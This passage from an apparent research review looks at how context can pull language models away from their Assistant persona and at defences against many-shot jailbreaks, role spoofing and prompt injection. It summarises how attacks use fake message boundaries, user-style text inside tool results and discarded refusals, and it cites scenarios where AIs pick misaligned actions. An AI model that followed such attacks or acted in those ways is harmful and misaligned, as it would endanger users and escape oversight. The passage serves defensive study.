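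An operator can also stop users from supplying false labels. Many-shot jailbreaks work partly because the compliant answers carry the same markers as the model's own replies. In *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) tested what happens if the operator strips these markers and the attacker has to make up substitutes. With 48 demonstrations, the share of acceptable replies from Llama-3.1-8B rose from about 55% to 99% on one set of harmful questions. On demonstrations of insulting the user, it rose from about 4% to between 27% and 46%, depending on which model judged the replies. Each added insult still helped the attacker about as much as before. Ackerman and Panickssery suspect that part of the protection came from the small model's failure to understand the substitute markers, in which case larger models would benefit less. Ordinary users would hardly notice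 the change, since few have any reason to type the markers.

### Tags or style?

All of this depends on the model identifying the speaker from the labels, so Ye and colleagues tested whether it does. They wrapped identical passages of web text in the tags for five roles (system, user, private reasoning, reply and tool output) and trained a linear probe to recognise the role from the model's activations. Because only the tags differed, the probe could learn only their effect. They then applied the probe to a real conversation about gardening.

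When the tags were correct, the probe gave the model's reasoning an average probability of 85% of being reasoning, compared with 83% without tags and 85% with tags that attributed the whole conversation to the user. Across four open models, text written in the style of a user but tagged as tool output still registered as the user's with a probability of 76–88%. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak a file, the success rate was 2% when the injected command registered least strongly as the user's and 70% when it registered most strongly.

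Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*, found more mixed results in newer models. They separated misleading content, such as a tool result that reads like a user's request, from misleading structure, such as imitation message boundaries around neutral text. Misleading content hardly ever fooled Gemini 3.6 Flash, but misleading structure did. GPT-5.4 was more vulnerable to content. Combining the two was highly effective against every model tested. On one set of office tasks, Claude Opus 5 carried out 30% of malicious requests that arrived this way in a tool result, compared with 29% when the user made them directly. The experimenters let the attacker insert any text, which a carefully designed tool would not allow.

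These mistakes are avoidable in principle, because genuine message boundaries use special tokens that no user or web page can produce. Edelman and colleagues think that models never learn to rely on these tokens because content and apparent structure almost always give the right answer in training. Training against one kind of deception does not fix this. After they trained Qwen3.5-27B to resist imitation boundaries, misleading content fooled it as easily as before. Training it to resist misleading content helped slightly against a few imitation boundaries, but not against those in Qwen's own format.

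If a text's style can lead a model to follow commands despite the text's label, it may also shape the model's character despite the label. Ye and colleagues speculate that an enthusiastic product page could make a model more enthusiastic, and so more likely to recommend the product, but they did not test this.

Edelman and colleagues propose comparing the true source of each passage with the source indicated by the model's activations. If the activations represent part of a tool result as the user's words, the software can flag it before the model acts. Their probe, trained on conversations made of random tokens, detected impersonation better than probes trained on actual injections, at false-alarm rates of up to 1%. The theorem of Ball and colleagues does not apply to this probe, because it covers only filters that cannot read the model's internals. But the probe detects only impersonation,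 so it would miss a web page that supplied evidence for a character in text that is not disguised as coming from another source.

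## Can text on the other side hold the model in character?

An operator can also leave the manipulator's text in place and act as a second sender with the opposite aim. For example, it can add a system prompt that describes a safe assistant, or sample conversations in which the Assistant refuses harmful requests.

If every item counted equally wherever it stood, the two senders' items would cancel one for one. Using the running example, with safe demonstrations that each subtract one nat,

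log-odds = −13.8 + (manipulator's demonstrations) − (safe demonstrations)

Ten safe demonstrations would move the crossover from 14 attack demonstrations to 24, and holding out against 200 would take 187 safe ones. The safe text has to grow with the attack, and Wolf and colleagues' protective prefix has the same limitation. Berczi and colleagues used Assistant answers as counter-evidence, and these undid much less of a heavily trained persona than of a lightly trained one. The operator usually has to write the safe text before knowing how long the attack will be, and every honest conversation has to include it too.

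Harmless text can protect even less than this. Dai and Patel (2026), in *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*, mixed two kinds of demonstration, one answering harmful requests and the other answering ordinary ones. They presented both as the model's earlier replies, then made a new harmful request. They fitted this formula:

log-odds of complying = constant + β₁ · log(harmful + 1) + β₂ · log(ordinary + 1)

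β₂ was −0.20 for Gemma-4-31B and −0.18 for Llama-3.1-8B, so 31 ordinary demonstrations roughly halve the odds of complying. Because of the logarithm, halving them again would take about a thousand. Ordinary demonstrations had no clear effect on OLMo-3.1-32B and made GPT-OSS-20B slightly more likely to comply.

It is surprising that ordinary demonstrations helped at all, since a callous character and the Assistant would answer an ordinary question in much the same way. Dai and Patel suggest that the answers reinforce a "helpful and harmless" persona. Whether they do may depend on training. In an early version of OLMo, ordinary demonstrations increased harmful compliance, and the increase disappeared after developers trained the model on comparisons between better and worse replies.

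### Adding examples to a system prompt

In *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested system prompts and safe demonstrations together on small models from Huawei, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta, using six published types of jailbreak. Three types assign the model an unrestricted or evil character. The other three put the request into verse, discourage refusals, or require the reply to open agreeably.

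The experimenters used two system prompts, both of which told the model to refuse harmful requests. One described a role, saying the model was a safe, helpful and harmless assistant. The other described a task, giving helpful, accurate and safe responses. The experimenters then added three demonstrations, either ordinary answers or refusals. The table shows the average share of safe responses to one set of 520 harmful requests across the five models with full results.

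| System prompt | No demonstrations | Three ordinary answers | Three refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | – | – |
| Role | 95% | 95% | 94% |
| Task | 91% | 85% | 82% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that demonstrations strengthen role prompts and weaken task prompts. But their reported gains of about two percentage points for role prompts exclude the one reasoning model, which became 5 points less safe with ordinary answers and 13 points less safe with refusals. Their averages for task prompts, however, include it. When all five models are included, the gain for role prompts disappears, and the average change across all four question sets is slightly negative. The loss with task prompts is larger but varies widely. Qwen-7B fell from 97% to 75% with ordinary answers, while Qwen3-8B improved by 5 points with ordinary answers and lost 11 with refusals.

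Wang and colleagues offer a Bayesian explanation for role prompts. The prompt concentrates probability on assistant-like characters, and safe answers then shift it further toward the safest of them. For task prompts, their explanation is based on the attention mechanism. Attention weights on earlier tokens add up to 1, so when the context also contains demonstrations of length L_F, an instruction of length L₀ gets a share of the attention of roughly L₀/(L₀ + L_F).

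Both arguments should apply to both prompts, which are similar in length, position and content. The experimenters also didn't measure attention. Three refusals should have helped under either prompt if demonstrations acted only as evidence about character, but under the task prompt they made four of the five models less safe. An operator therefore can't assume that an example of good behaviour will encourage more of it.

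A description of the Assistant may also be weaker evidence than examples of some other character. Gupta, Corona and colleagues found in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (2025) that a record of coin flips outweighed an explicit statement of the coin's bias. With characters, though, a description can work better than examples. Sturgeon and colleagues' system prompts produced obscure characters that 32 biographical facts did not.

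### One refusal at the end

Chen and colleagues got much better results from a single demonstration. Their defence, SafeEnd, follows the user's request with a fixed question about bypassing security checks and a short refusal. They tested it against many-shot jailbreaks and two multi-turn attacks, Crescendo and X-Teaming. The table shows how often attacks succeeded on one benchmark, without and with SafeEnd.

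| Model | Many-shot | Crescendo | X-Teaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.5% → 4.2% | 77.0% → 0% | 60.0% → 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.5% → 3.5% | 48.8% → 0% | 42.0% → 0% |
| GPT-4o | 10.2% → 4.5% | 46.0% → 0% | 89.3% → 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.5% → 4.2% | 57.0% → 0% | 36.4% → 0% |

The defence added about 0.05 seconds to a reply. On two tests of harmless questions, the two small models refused at most 1.6 percentage points more often. Llama's average score on seven benchmarks of ordinary ability fell from 33.9 to 33.6. Another defence, which inserts ten safety examples into the prompt, still let 55% of many-shot attacks on Llama succeed.

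Chen and colleagues say that these attacks used 32 harmful demonstrations, but elsewhere they report the same many-shot rates for 64 demonstrations (Llama) and 256 (Qwen). The result is puzzling with any of these counts, because if all items had equal weight, one refusal would cancel only one harmful demonstration and leave at least 31. So either an item's position matters, or a refusal has far more weight than a harmful answer.

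To test the effect of position, the experimenters put the same refusal at different points in Llama's context. The last column gives the success rates as log-odds, which are approximate because each rate is an average over many requests.

| Position of the refusal | Successful attacks | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| No refusal | 63.5% | – |
| Start of the context | 58.0% | −0.2 nats |
| Middle of the harmful demonstrations | 42.5% | −0.9 nats |
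| After the user's request | 4.2% | −3.7 nats |

The same words had about sixteen times as much effect at the end as at the start, so their content cannot be the whole explanation. One possibility is that models forget. Zhang, Yang and Wang (2025), in *Large Language Models as Discounted Bayesian Filters*, describe a learner that shrinks its old belief slightly each time it sees something new:

new log-odds = g × old log-odds + new evidence

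If g is below 1, an item k places back keeps gᵏ of its weight. Zhang and colleagues gave small models 100 rolls of a loaded die, or 100 numbers from a bell curve, and changed the die or the curve halfway through. Every model behaved as if g was below 1, and instruction-tuned models discounted older items faster. Some discounting makes sense when the source of the data can change, as it did in this test and as it does when a text switches speaker.

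Forgetting fits the way a refusal's effect varies with its position well. If each of 32 harmful demonstrations reduced the weight of earlier evidence by 9%, a refusal worth 3.7 nats at the end would be worth 0.8 in the middle and 0.2 at the start. But forgetting doesn't explain why the refusal is worth 3.7 nats at the end. At that rate, a long run of harmful demonstrations adds up to about eleven times the weight of the newest one, and a refusal with the same weight as the newest one would undo only about a fifth of that total. The refusal must therefore be much stronger evidence than a harmful answer, or gain extra force from its place after the request.

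Other studies of order disagree with one another. Dai and Patel also found that the latest demonstrations had the most influence on harmful compliance. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026), the last of twelve demonstrations received only about twice as much attention as the first, and other parts of the network cancelled this difference on average. *Lost-in-the-Later* (2025) found the opposite bias. When models had to use information from a list of 50 sentences, they used the later sentences less.

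SafeEnd's success seems to come mainly from the refusal's position, but the data don't show whether position matters because the refusal is recent or because it comes after the request. Putting the refusal immediately before the request would test this. Scores on ordinary questions barely changed, so the refusal doesn't simply stop the model from answering. It may work partly as a reminder, since it includes an instruction for the user to follow security guidelines.

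Attack success rates with SafeEnd also stayed low as the number of harmful demonstrations rose from 32 to 256. This is weaker evidence against simple addition than it seems, because a constant shift could also keep the rates low. Without the defence, the success rate on Qwen rose from 22% to 39.5% over that range. A constant shift of 2.9 nats would lower those rates to 1.5% and 3.5%, and the measured rates with SafeEnd never exceeded 3.5%. The operator's software has the advantage of writing last, but none of the attacks was designed with SafeEnd in mind, and an attacker who expects the refusal could prepare for it.

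Forgetting would also weaken a model's prior. In the running example, if g is 0.9 and each new demonstration adds one nat, the persona passes even odds after nine demonstrations instead of fourteen. A protective system prompt would fade too unless the operator repeated it.

### When opposing senders reveal the truth

In the courtroom, a second sender can do much more than cancel the first. Suppose the defence can also order investigations, and the judge sees every result and knows how each side obtained it. The prosecutor's biased investigation leads to 60 convictions, half of them wrongful. The defence can respond with a test that identifies, on average, one of the 30 guilty defendants with certainty. The remaining 59 are then slightly more likely to be innocent than guilty, so the judge acquits them, and the number of convictions falls from 60 to 1.

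The prosecutor would do better with a perfect investigation, which guarantees 30 convictions whatever the defence does. The defence can also order one, which guarantees no more than 30. In equilibrium, where neither side could gain by changing only its own choice, there are therefore exactly 30 convictions. Ravindran and Cui (2020) prove in *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games* that with two possible states and directly opposed senders, the receiver learns the truth in every equilibrium, unless the senders don't care what it believes.

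*Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2017) found that competition between senders can increase or decrease the information they reveal. Competing senders never reveal less than they would if they colluded when, roughly, each can bring about any more informative outcome by itself. Ravindran and Cui add that if senders can choose only from a very limited set of experiments, even direct opposition can leave the receiver knowing less.

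These results also assume that the receiver understands where the evidence came from. Suppose each lawyer runs many weak tests, shows three favourable results and hides the rest. The two sides' results cancel, so a naive judge who adds up all six returns to a 30% belief in guilt, whether or not the defendant is guilty. Demonstrations in a model's context are similar, because a user can write callous answers and an operator can write refusals whatever the truth is.

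Milgrom and Roberts (1986) found in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* that competition between senders is generally not enough to protect an unsophisticated receiver. But when senders can prove what they say and their interests are sufficiently opposed, the receiver may need little or no sophistication. If a prosecutor and a defence lawyer have the same file, for example, the prosecutor will show every page that points to guilt and the defence every page that points to innocence, so even a naive judge sees all the relevant pages. An operator could give a model similar protection by having software retrieve the complete email thread whenever a user pastes in part of it.

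Senders may also compete over how to interpret evidence that everyone has seen. In *Using Models to Persuade*, Schwartzstein and Sunderam (2021) study receivers who find an interpretation more convincing when it fits past data better. Competition pushes senders towards interpretations that fit well, but these change beliefs less, so the data tend to have less influence. A receiver can do better by committing in advance to a policy for how it responds. *Multi-Sender Bayesian Persuasion with Imperfect Information* (2026) proves that some randomised policies can make honesty an equilibrium for several imperfectly informed senders. For a language model, the developer or operator would have to set that policy.

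### The model's own refusals and lapses

The model adds evidence about its character each time it replies. Suppose, for illustration, that a callous persona has a posterior of 1% and complies with 90% of harmful requests, while the Assistant complies with 2%. The table shows how one reply changes a strict mixture.

| Latest reply | Posterior of the persona | Chance of complying with the next request |
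|---|---|---|
| None yet | 1% | 2.9% |
| Refusal | 0.1% | 2.1% |
| Harmful answer | 31% | 30% |

A single refusal hardly changes the next reply because the model was very likely to refuse anyway. But refusals add up, and after five of them it would take three harmful answers to bring the persona's probability back to 1%. If the model gives older evidence less weight, a recent harmful answer could outweigh a long record of refusals.

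The experimental evidence for this is indirect. When Chen and colleagues put a refusal in the context, Crescendo's success rate on Llama fell from 77% to 71.5% with the refusal at the start, to 56% with it in the middle and to zero with it at the end. But they wrote the refusal themselves, as a jailbreaker writes harmful answers for the model, so the test shows how the model responds to words attributed to it.

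A lapse can also begin within a reply. Of the six jailbreaks Wang and colleagues tested on one of Huawei's models, the most effective required the model to open its reply agreeably. It reduced safe responses to 63%, compared with 72% to 97% for the three that assigned a character. Once the model has written such an opening, its own words suggest a speaker who is going to comply. The result also fits the older explanation that closely following instructions conflicts with safety training.

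Dai and Patel started every demonstrated answer with a fixed phrase and checked whether models copied it. Some models used the phrase even when they refused, while others ignored everything in the demonstrations once they refused. In the second group, refusing seems to override the context rather than compete with it.

Many chat products let a user discard a reply and ask for another. A user who discards every refusal and keeps every lapse leaves a history of only lapses, with no refusals to offset them. The operator can prevent this by keeping the discarded refusals in the model's context.

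## Can training give the model a starting belief that context cannot overturn?

Filters and counter-evidence act during a conversation, but a developer can also change the model beforehand. Training sets a persona's starting log-odds and determines how much each item of context adds to them. A developer could try to lower the starting log-odds, reduce how much each item adds, or remove the persona from the model. The developer could also keep the network's internal state near the Assistant while it runs, without changing the trained weights. The table shows how each change would affect the running example.

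| Change to the model | Demonstrations needed for even odds |
|---|---|
| None | 14 |
| Prior weight cut from one in a million to one in a billion | 21 |
| Evidence per demonstration cut from 1 nat to 0.1 | 139 |
| Persona removed (prior weight of zero) | No number is enough |
| Internal state held so that the persona never passes 1% | No number is enough |

Any of these changes could also stop the model from playing characters that users have good reasons to ask for.

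### Lowering the prior weight

An attacker needs only seven more demonstrations to offset a thousandfold cut in the prior weight. Discounting raises that number, but an attacker with enough room in the context can still supply the extra demonstrations.

Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, looked at whether post-training does anything more than this. They derived a formula for how a Bayesian's predictions improve as examples accumulate, fitted it to models before and after post-training, and checked which terms had changed. Rearranged as log-odds for one task against its alternative, the formula is

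log-odds = log [ p / (1 − p) ] + n · K · log (P₁ / P₀)

The evidence per example, β, is K · log(P₁/P₀), where P₁ is the probability of one of the task's own examples under the task, P₀ is its probability under the alternative, and K is an efficiency term that allows for examples being more or less informative. If P₁ is 0.9, P₀ is 0.33 and K is 1, each example adds one nat of evidence.

Arora and colleagues first trained small networks on synthetic text drawn equally from five hidden processes. The fitted prior weights came out roughly equal, as they should. The researchers then trained the networks further on text from only one process. A little of this training changed the prior weights a great deal but left the networks' knowledge of each process largely intact. The shift to the favoured process was abrupt, and larger networks needed more training to reach it. With enough training, the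 networks also became worse at predicting the other four processes. A different method, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected outputs, made predictions worse even for the favoured process.

Arora and colleagues also compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after instruction tuning, using harmful requests and three tests of undesirable personality traits. Tuning lowered the prior weight of the unsafe behaviours, but the posterior still rose to nearly 1 as demonstrations accumulated. They suggest this may be because developers use much less computation for tuning than for pre-training.

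Since non-Bayesian formulas fit about as well, the fitted prior weights are only as reliable as the Bayesian formula. The formula doesn't discount later examples, for instance, so the fit may attribute some of that effect to another term. But the tuned model did return to unsafe behaviour when given enough demonstrations, and that result doesn't depend on any formula. The Bayesian formula may be most useful for prediction. On the synthetic data, a fit to the first 5% of each curve predicted the rest more accurately than three rival formulas did, so a developer might be able to estimate from a few demonstrations how many would bring the unsafe behaviour back.

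### Making each demonstration count for less

Earlier work on many-shot jailbreaks had also found that post-training leaves the effect of added demonstrations almost unchanged. Anil, Durmus and colleagues, in *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, studied Claude 2.0 and other models of 2023, and found that resistance to a harmful reply falls as a power of the number of demonstrations:

average of −log P(harmful reply) = C / n^α + constant

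C measures how resistant the model is at the start, and α measures how quickly demonstrations reduce that resistance. Ordinary post-training and training the models to respond harmlessly to this kind of attack both raised C, but neither reduced α. If α is 0.5 and the constant is zero, doubling C means an attacker needs four times as many demonstrations, which might be enough protection for a model with a short context. Anil and colleagues also found that α was higher in larger models, and that harmless tasks follow the same kind of law. They warned that it might be hard to block harmful learning from examples without also blocking useful learning.

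A year later, Ackerman and Panickssery managed to do this in one small model, Llama-3.1-8B. They trained it on about 4,000 examples. Some were attacks with 8 to 65 demonstrations, each followed by an appropriate reply, and half of these replaced the real speaker markers with made-up ones. The rest were ordinary conversations and number puzzles that the model could solve only by learning from examples.

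After this training, extra demonstrations no longer made the harmful reply more probable on three of the four test sets. With 48 demonstrations in the context, the share of acceptable replies rose to at least 97% on insults, where the original model had almost always given the harmful reply, and to 98% on one set of harmful questions. The model still learned a new harmless task from examples as well as it had before, and it refused fewer harmless requests. This is close to what one would recommend based on the 1/ε cap, since the model had in effect learned to treat a long run of harmful answers as weak evidence about how it should answer next.

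The protection may not extend to much longer attacks. Anil and colleagues trained on attacks with up to ten demonstrations and tested with up to thirty, while Ackerman and Panickssery did not test beyond the lengths they trained on. On the fourth test set, demonstrations still had some effect, and Ackerman and Panickssery project that the attack would start to work at about 256 demonstrations, roughly four times what fits in the model's context. They attribute their better results to the made-up markers, without which the training did not generalise.

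The retrained model also did worse in ordinary use. When other models compared replies from long, harmless conversations, they preferred the original model's 52–59% of the time and the retrained model's 18–23%. The retrained model had lost some of its usual explanatory style. Ackerman and Panickssery expect that training on a larger and more varied set of ordinary conversations would prevent this.

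Of all the changes to the model's weights, this one has the best evidence that it works against long contexts, and it still lets the model learn from harmless examples in its context. But it only covers patterns the developer thought to include. Nobody has shown that training against insults and harmful answers would stop a list of innocuous biographical facts from leading the model to adopt Hitler's persona.

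### Changing which characters the model learns

Context cannot raise the weight of a persona that a model never learned, because that persona has no prior weight. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested how much a model's behaviour depends on the AI characters in its pre-training text in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 500 billion tokens, then on another 50 billion of higher quality. They left one model's text unchanged. For another, they filtered out most discussion of AI, discarding about 9% of the documents. For two more, they added synthetic documents about AIs in high-stakes situations, which made up about 1% of each model's text. The AIs in these documents behaved badly for one model and well for the other.

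The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it thousands of scenarios with two possible actions. In one scenario, an AI designing its successor could make the new system loyal to its developers' goals or to its own. The scenarios fell into two groups, and the synthetic documents covered situations like those in the first group only. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before any post-training.

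| Pre-training text | Questions related to the added documents | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

Adding documents about good characters to the training data worked much better than removing documents about bad ones. Many of the added documents show an AI considering the misaligned action and rejecting it, whereas the filtered data contained almost nothing about AIs facing such choices. A filter for AI text also leaves in all the text about ambitious or deceitful humans, and a model can draw on those characters too.

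The effect lasted through post-training. With a system prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model that had read about well-behaved AIs chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the unchanged model. Developers may not need to start from scratch. Adding a tenth as many synthetic documents in the last 1% of pre-training gave a rate of 15.2% after post-training, against 13.2% when the documents appeared throughout. The average score on seven tests of ability fell by two to four percentage points.

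Marks and colleagues recommend adding such role models, especially for traits that are rare in fiction. For example, an AI may need to be comfortable with being switched off or able to work alongside many copies of itself, and few characters in novels have needed these traits. They suggest that Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of the character it wants Claude to have, partly serves to create a new type of character for training to draw out.

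These results concern the model's default character, which depends on prior weight. A fall from 45% to 9% is a shift of about 2.1 nats in log-odds. The conversion is rough because the percentages are averages over many questions, but in the running example 2.1 nats would equal the effect of two or three demonstrations. None of the scenarios included a long context designed to bring out another persona. In a separate test, the added documents did not prevent models from becoming broadly misaligned after narrow training on bad behaviour.

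Developers can also try to delete a behaviour after training. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) tested this with pruning, which removes selected weights from a network. Further training on harmless data tends to weaken a model's safeguards, so the experimenters gave pruned and unpruned models the same harmless training and scored how harmful their answers were on a scale from 0 to 1. Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.30 without pruning and 0.04 with it, while Qwen2.5-32B scored 0.22 without pruning and 0.15 with it. Pruning helped, but some harmful behaviour remained, so the behaviour's prior weight had not fallen to zero. The test also used training, rather than demonstrations in the context, to bring the behaviour back.

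Complete removal would do the most harm to legitimate users, because a model that has learned nothing about how murderers think cannot write a convincing one for a novelist. It also might not make the model safer. Tice and colleagues cite work finding that some toxic text in pre-training makes toxic behaviour easier to train away, and their own results tentatively suggest the same. After post-training, the model trained on extra stories about badly behaved AIs chose misaligned actions less often than the model trained without them.

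### Training the Assistant's character

Companies also use post-training to give the Assistant particular traits, a process they call character training. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) published an open version of the method in *Open Character Training* and applied it to three small models. They described each of eleven personas in about ten first-person statements. The personas included a sarcastic one, a loving one and a saboteur who hides malice in helpful-sounding advice. A larger model answered questions in character, and the researchers trained the small model to favor those answers over its own. The small model then wrote 10,000 reflections on its own character and held 2,000 conversations with itself, and the researchers trained it on these too.

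One test of how deep the change went was to tell the models to drop any role-play and answer as their real selves. Models given a persona by a system prompt often went back to sounding like an ordinary assistant. Activation steering preserved the persona well on two of the three models but poorly on Qwen 2.5 7B. Character training was the most robust method on average.

In a second test, the trained model continued a conversation that already contained a reply from the original model. A classifier then tried to identify the persona from the new reply. The scores below account for both the classifier's misses and its false identifications, and a perfect score is 1.

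| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers in character only | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| Answers, reflections and conversations | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |

The reflections and conversations evidently made the persona less sensitive to an earlier out-of-character reply. This fits Sturgeon and colleagues' finding that models with character training defend their character's claims much more often than models trained on role-play.

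Both tests, though, used only weak evidence, either one instruction or one reply. A higher starting value for the trained persona would be enough to pass them, so they don't show how well the persona would hold up against a hundred demonstrations. Telling the model to answer as its real self is also an odd attack if its default character has changed, because the model can obey by staying in character. A developer could use the same method to make a bad character, such as the saboteur, just as stable.

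Maiya and colleagues report that only training on the saboteur persona noticeably reduced general ability, but Qwen's results with the two benevolent personas they tested were mixed. Its score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell by about seven points with both, while its score on another test rose by more than ten. The researchers did not measure whether a trained model could still play a different character when a user asked.

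How a developer trains in a trait can also have side effects. If training examples are evidence about character, an Assistant trained to falsely deny knowing its system prompt becomes more like a character who lies. Marks and colleagues therefore prefer training it to say that it can't reveal the prompt. They also warn that training the Assistant to deny having emotions might teach the model that the Assistant is hiding something.

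### Holding the model near the Assistant

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, measured how closely a model's internal state matches that of its default character, and then kept the state from moving too far away. They had three models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) play 275 roles, such as consultant, ghost and jester, and answer the same 240 questions in each. They averaged the activations for each role, using only replies that were sufficiently in character, and for the model's ordinary replies. The Assistant Axis is the average for ordinary replies minus the average across all the roles.

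The roles differed from one another mainly along a direction almost identical to this axis, with reviewers, consultants and the default Assistant at one end and bards, ghosts and hermits at the other. The axis also had a related meaning in models without post-training. When the researchers pushed two such models towards the Assistant end and had them complete a sentence about their job, the answers more often described therapists and consultants and less often mentioned a religious purpose. Post-training therefore seems to build the Assistant partly from helpful human characters that the model had already learned.

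Lu and colleagues then simulated conversations of up to 15 turns in which no one was attempting a jailbreak. The models stayed close to the Assistant while they helped with code and writing, but drifted away when users discussed emotional problems or questioned them about their own nature. In one conversation, Llama ended up encouraging a user who was contemplating suicide.

The content of the latest user message accounted for 53–77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far it had moved since the previous reply. If the model were adding each message's evidence to a running total, we would expect the message to predict the movement better than the position. This pattern in the drift counts against the simplest Bayesian account, although a model that quickly forgets older evidence could produce the same pattern, and a position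 on the axis is not itself a posterior.

Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training ties a model only loosely to the Assistant. Their remedy, activation capping, sets a minimum position on the axis:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here h is the activations at one layer, v is the axis, ⟨h, v⟩ is the current position along it and τ is the minimum. The formula changes nothing if the position is above τ, and otherwise adds just enough of v to raise it to τ. The steering term in Bigelow and colleagues' law adds a constant amount, which only delays the crossover. A minimum would add a larger correction as the evidence grew, so a longer context would not overcome it.

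The researchers tested capping on Qwen and Llama with 1,100 jailbreaks that assign the model a harmful persona. Without capping, such jailbreaks had succeeded 65% to 89% of the time across the three models, compared with at most 4.5% for the same kinds of harmful question asked directly. Capping reduced harmful replies by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on tests of instruction-following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. The best setting acted on 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. The researchers chose that setting using these same tests, so it may do slightly worse on new ones.

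Even with capping, at least a quarter of the jailbreaks would still have worked. One likely reason is that the axis measures distance from the Assistant, which is only loosely related to harm. An angel and a demon are about equally far from the Assistant, but a model playing the demon gives more harmful answers. A context could also change behaviour in directions that the axis does not capture, because capping holds only one component of the internal state in place and the persona's probability also depends on others (see the table at the start of this section).

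None of Lu and colleagues' models was among the strongest available, and none used step-by-step reasoning. *ContextEcho* tested 23 newer models from ten organisations by putting a real coding session in the context and then asking unrelated questions, such as what the model's favourite programming language was. A typical model says it has no preferences when asked in a fresh conversation, but after the session it might name Python. On a scale from 0 to 3 of how Assistant-like the models sounded, 17 of the 23 scored at least 0.3 points lower after the session than after meaningless filler of the same length. Neither the developer nor the amount of reasoning explained which models drifted.

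This drift was already present at the earliest point tested and did not grow steadily with session length. Sessions from unrelated projects had a similar effect, so the cause seems to be coding work in general. One short exchange reminding the model of its role restored the usual manner in nearly every model measured, but control exchanges suggested that other interruptions could do much the same. The study shows that newer post-training had not fixed the Assistant's manner in place. Naming a favourite language is harmless, though, and there is no evidence here that these models had moved any closer to a dangerous persona.

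### The price in steerability

A defence that makes every character other than the Assistant less probable can hurt honest users more than attackers. Suppose a pirate has a prior probability of one in a million, and a user's request to play one provides 16 nats of evidence. The request raises the pirate's probability to 90%. If training makes every character other than the Assistant a thousand times less probable, the same request raises it to only 0.9%. An attacker can make up the difference with seven more demonstrations, but most users will write one sentence and give up when it doesn't work.

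A strong default already interferes with some customisation. *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) prompted models from three developers to be sarcastic or cold, then tracked them through 100-turn conversations. The cold persona grew warmer in all three, and the sarcastic one softened, especially in the DeepSeek and GPT models, as each model moved back towards its own default. In a strict mixture, a persona's own replies should help sustain it, so something else must have caused the drift. Perhaps the model gave the original prompt less and less weight.

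Similarly, *Faithful Persona Steering under Incongruity via Dual-Stream Refinement* (2026) found that models asked to answer as an unusual person often fell back on generic answers. One earlier exchange in character improved their accuracy by 5% to 23%, and several rounds of refinement improved it much further. Users who want an unusual but harmless character therefore rely on accumulated context, just as attackers do.

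Activation capping may have a drawback of this kind too. Requests to write in a particular voice were among those that moved models away from the Assistant, so capping would affect the replies that a novelist wants. Lu and colleagues did not include fiction in their tests of ability. In one example, a capped Qwen still agreed to play a broker who deals in inside information, but it suggested legal alternatives or refused when the user asked for unethical help. This is a good way to respond to someone who wants to trade on the information, but it would not help someone writing a crime novel.

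Some of the conflict disappears if the Assistant plays the character, as an actor would, instead of being replaced by it. Maiya and colleagues draw this distinction, and Lu and colleagues found that models asked to be a lawyer or an economist would usually take on the job while still describing themselves as AI systems. A callous line in a story is then evidence about the character, so the developer can make the Assistant's own prior weight as high as they like. The Assistant must still decide what the character may say, since working instructions for a weapon are just as dangerous in a villain's dialogue, but it can do so without stopping the story.

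Training can also try to make the persona respond only to good evidence. *Toward Robust Personalized Alignment for LLMs* (2026) tests a method called CORE for assistants that adapt to a particular user over a long dialogue. CORE changes the persona when the dialogue gives clear evidence for the change, and keeps the existing one when the evidence is ambiguous or contradictory. In tests that included social pressure, it reduced unwanted drift by about a fifth and still followed real changes in preference. Its protection depends on telling good evidence from bad, and a determined manipulator will try to supply text that looks like good evidence.

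## How far can context still push the strongest current models?

Most of the experiments so far used small or older models. AI companies, security firms and government institutes attack the strongest models and publish how often the attacks succeed. For a single product in late 2026, the published rates range from 0.1% to 57%, mainly because the attackers chose their text in different ways.

### Fixed and adaptive attacks on one product

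The most detailed figures come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, two months before the model's successor came out. One set of figures comes from a fixed test of prompt injection. The security company Gray Swan took the attacks from a public competition described by Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), keeping 1,804 that worked on many models. They cover 37 scenarios, such as leaking private data or making a payment.

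A single attack from this set succeeded 0.1% of the time against Fable 5.1, and an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 1.0% of the time. With 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 9.2% of the time against Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most resistant model from another company, and between 24% and 53% of the time against most of the others.

Nobody wrote those attacks for Fable 5.1. Anthropic also reports tests with more determined attackers. For coding and for operating a computer through its screen, Gray Swan used an automated attacker it had optimised on the same scenarios as the test. For web browsing, professional testers developed attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7. The added safeguards in the table include probes that check what the agent reads for injected instructions. For browsing only, they also include a classifier that can block the agent's actions.

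| Test of Fable 5.1 | Attempts per scenario | Success without added safeguards | Success with added safeguards |
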